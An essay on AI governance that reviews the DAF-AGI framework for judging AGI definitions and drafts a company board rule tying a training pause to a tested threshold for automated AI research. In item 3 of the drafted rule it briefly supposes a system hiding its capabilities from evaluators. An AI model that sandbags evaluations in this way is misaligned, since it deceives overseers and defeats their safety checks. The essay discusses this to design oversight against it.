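A board that is offered a definition of AGI, or of something narrower, needs a way to decide whether it is fit to use. DAF-AGI, which Aguilera Briones published in June 2026, is meant for people in this position. It includes five criteria for scoring how well a definition could settle a public dispute, and an audit of who writes, certifies and may revise the definition. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank definitions without measuring how far apart they are, so a board shouldn't add them up.

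In the framework's main table, Aguilera Briones applies the criteria and the audit to five families of definition, and to the view that people should not give a yes-or-no verdict. The definitions are then tested on the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance support the claim. Those based on mental abilities, learning efficiency or a classification of capabilities do not, and the economic ones leave it undecided.

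The exercise shows why the claim sounds impressive. "Well-educated adult" sounds demanding because Hendrycks and colleagues use it in a definition that requires the full range of mental abilities. The claim keeps the comparison but replaces the full range with "many", so a system could meet it and still be far worse than the adult at other things.

The scores deserve less confidence. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, invented the criteria, did all the scoring and picked the test case, and says that independent people still need to try the framework. If two of them ranked the same definitions differently, the table would mostly reflect one person's views. The evidence also comes from 2024 and 2025, before Astra. Aguilera Briones examines company safety thresholds and contractual triggers only through the audit and doesn't score them.

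For a board, the audit is probably the more valuable half. It requires only answers to some blunt questions, not scores, and the answers are often embarrassing. Aguilera Briones wants institutions that adopt a definition from elsewhere to be able to contest and revise it. A bank whose plans take effect "when OpenAI declares AGI" is letting a supplier decide when it acts.

### One board rule, rewritten

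Suppose the board of an AI company has resolved to "act when we reach AGI" because the directors were afraid that AI would take over the company's research and improve faster than anyone could test it. The resolution doesn't mention this fear or define "act". A replacement resolution might have these parts.

1. The ability is completing AI research projects without human help, from the first idea to the written result.
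2. For the test, an evaluator chooses 40 projects at random every six months from those that staff have finished but not published. The company's best internal system, with all the software that staff normally use, attempts each one on a fixed budget. Outside researchers grade the results without knowing whether a person or a machine produced them. The threshold is 15 acceptable projects.
3. The decider is the evaluator, an outside organisation that receives the same fee whatever it finds and can publish its verdict without permission. It can also declare the threshold met on other evidence, in case the system is hiding what it can do.
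4. As a consequence, the company starts no training run larger than its largest so far until the board's safety committee has accepted a written argument that the run is safe.
5. The board reviews the rule every twelve months. If it misses the date, the company has to behave as though the system had passed the threshold.

The board's choice of 15 as the threshold depends on which mistake it is more willing to risk. Suppose the directors are worried about a system that can do half of all such projects. That system would complete fewer than 15 out of 40 about 4 percent of the time, through bad luck in the choice of projects, and the company would carry on when it should have stopped. A system that can do only a quarter of them would reach 15 about 5 percent of the time and cause a needless delay. With a threshold of 20, the test would miss the more capable system more than 40 percent of the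 time.

OpenAI has taken some steps toward letting an outside party decide. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. But the rule above would have the evaluator decide as well as assess, and few companies would happily hand over that power. The fourth part also resembles a requirement OpenAI now favours. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of a certain type, with no threshold.

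The audit from DAF-AGI shows what the rewriting changes.

| Audit question | "Act when we reach AGI" | OpenAI's Critical rating for hacking | The rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition? | Nobody yet | OpenAI | The board |
| Who gains from a verdict? | Executives, who can put off acting by denying that a system is AGI | OpenAI, which can release a model sooner if it rates the model lower | The company still gains from a "no", but the evaluator doesn't |
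| Who certifies it? | Unstated | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | The outside evaluator |
| Can outsiders check? | No | Partly, from the results OpenAI publishes | Partly, from the evaluator's verdict, because the projects stay confidential |
| Who may revise it? | The directors, without telling anyone | OpenAI's leaders | The board, once a year |

Under the last row, the board could still raise the threshold to 30 the week after a system completed 16 projects. It could prevent this by making any change apply only to systems that the company hasn't started training.

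The rewritten rule doesn't cover a system that is hopeless at research but could talk thousands of people into fraud, which the old resolution might have covered. The directors would need a separate rule for that, and another for hacking. They could add a clause that lets the safety committee impose the same consequence whenever a system's abilities together seem equally dangerous. That would bring back some of the old resolution's vagueness, but this time a named body would apply it.

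The rewritten rule will also become outdated. In five years "research project" may mean something different, or the company may have no human projects left for comparison. "AGI" will probably still be in use, and people will still have some idea what it refers to.

A less obvious drawback of specific thresholds is that they can stop people from thinking. If a rule is triggered by "AGI", a worried director can argue that the system now qualifies. But if the trigger is completing 15 projects and the system has completed 12, the chair can reply that the rule doesn't apply yet and move on to the next item.
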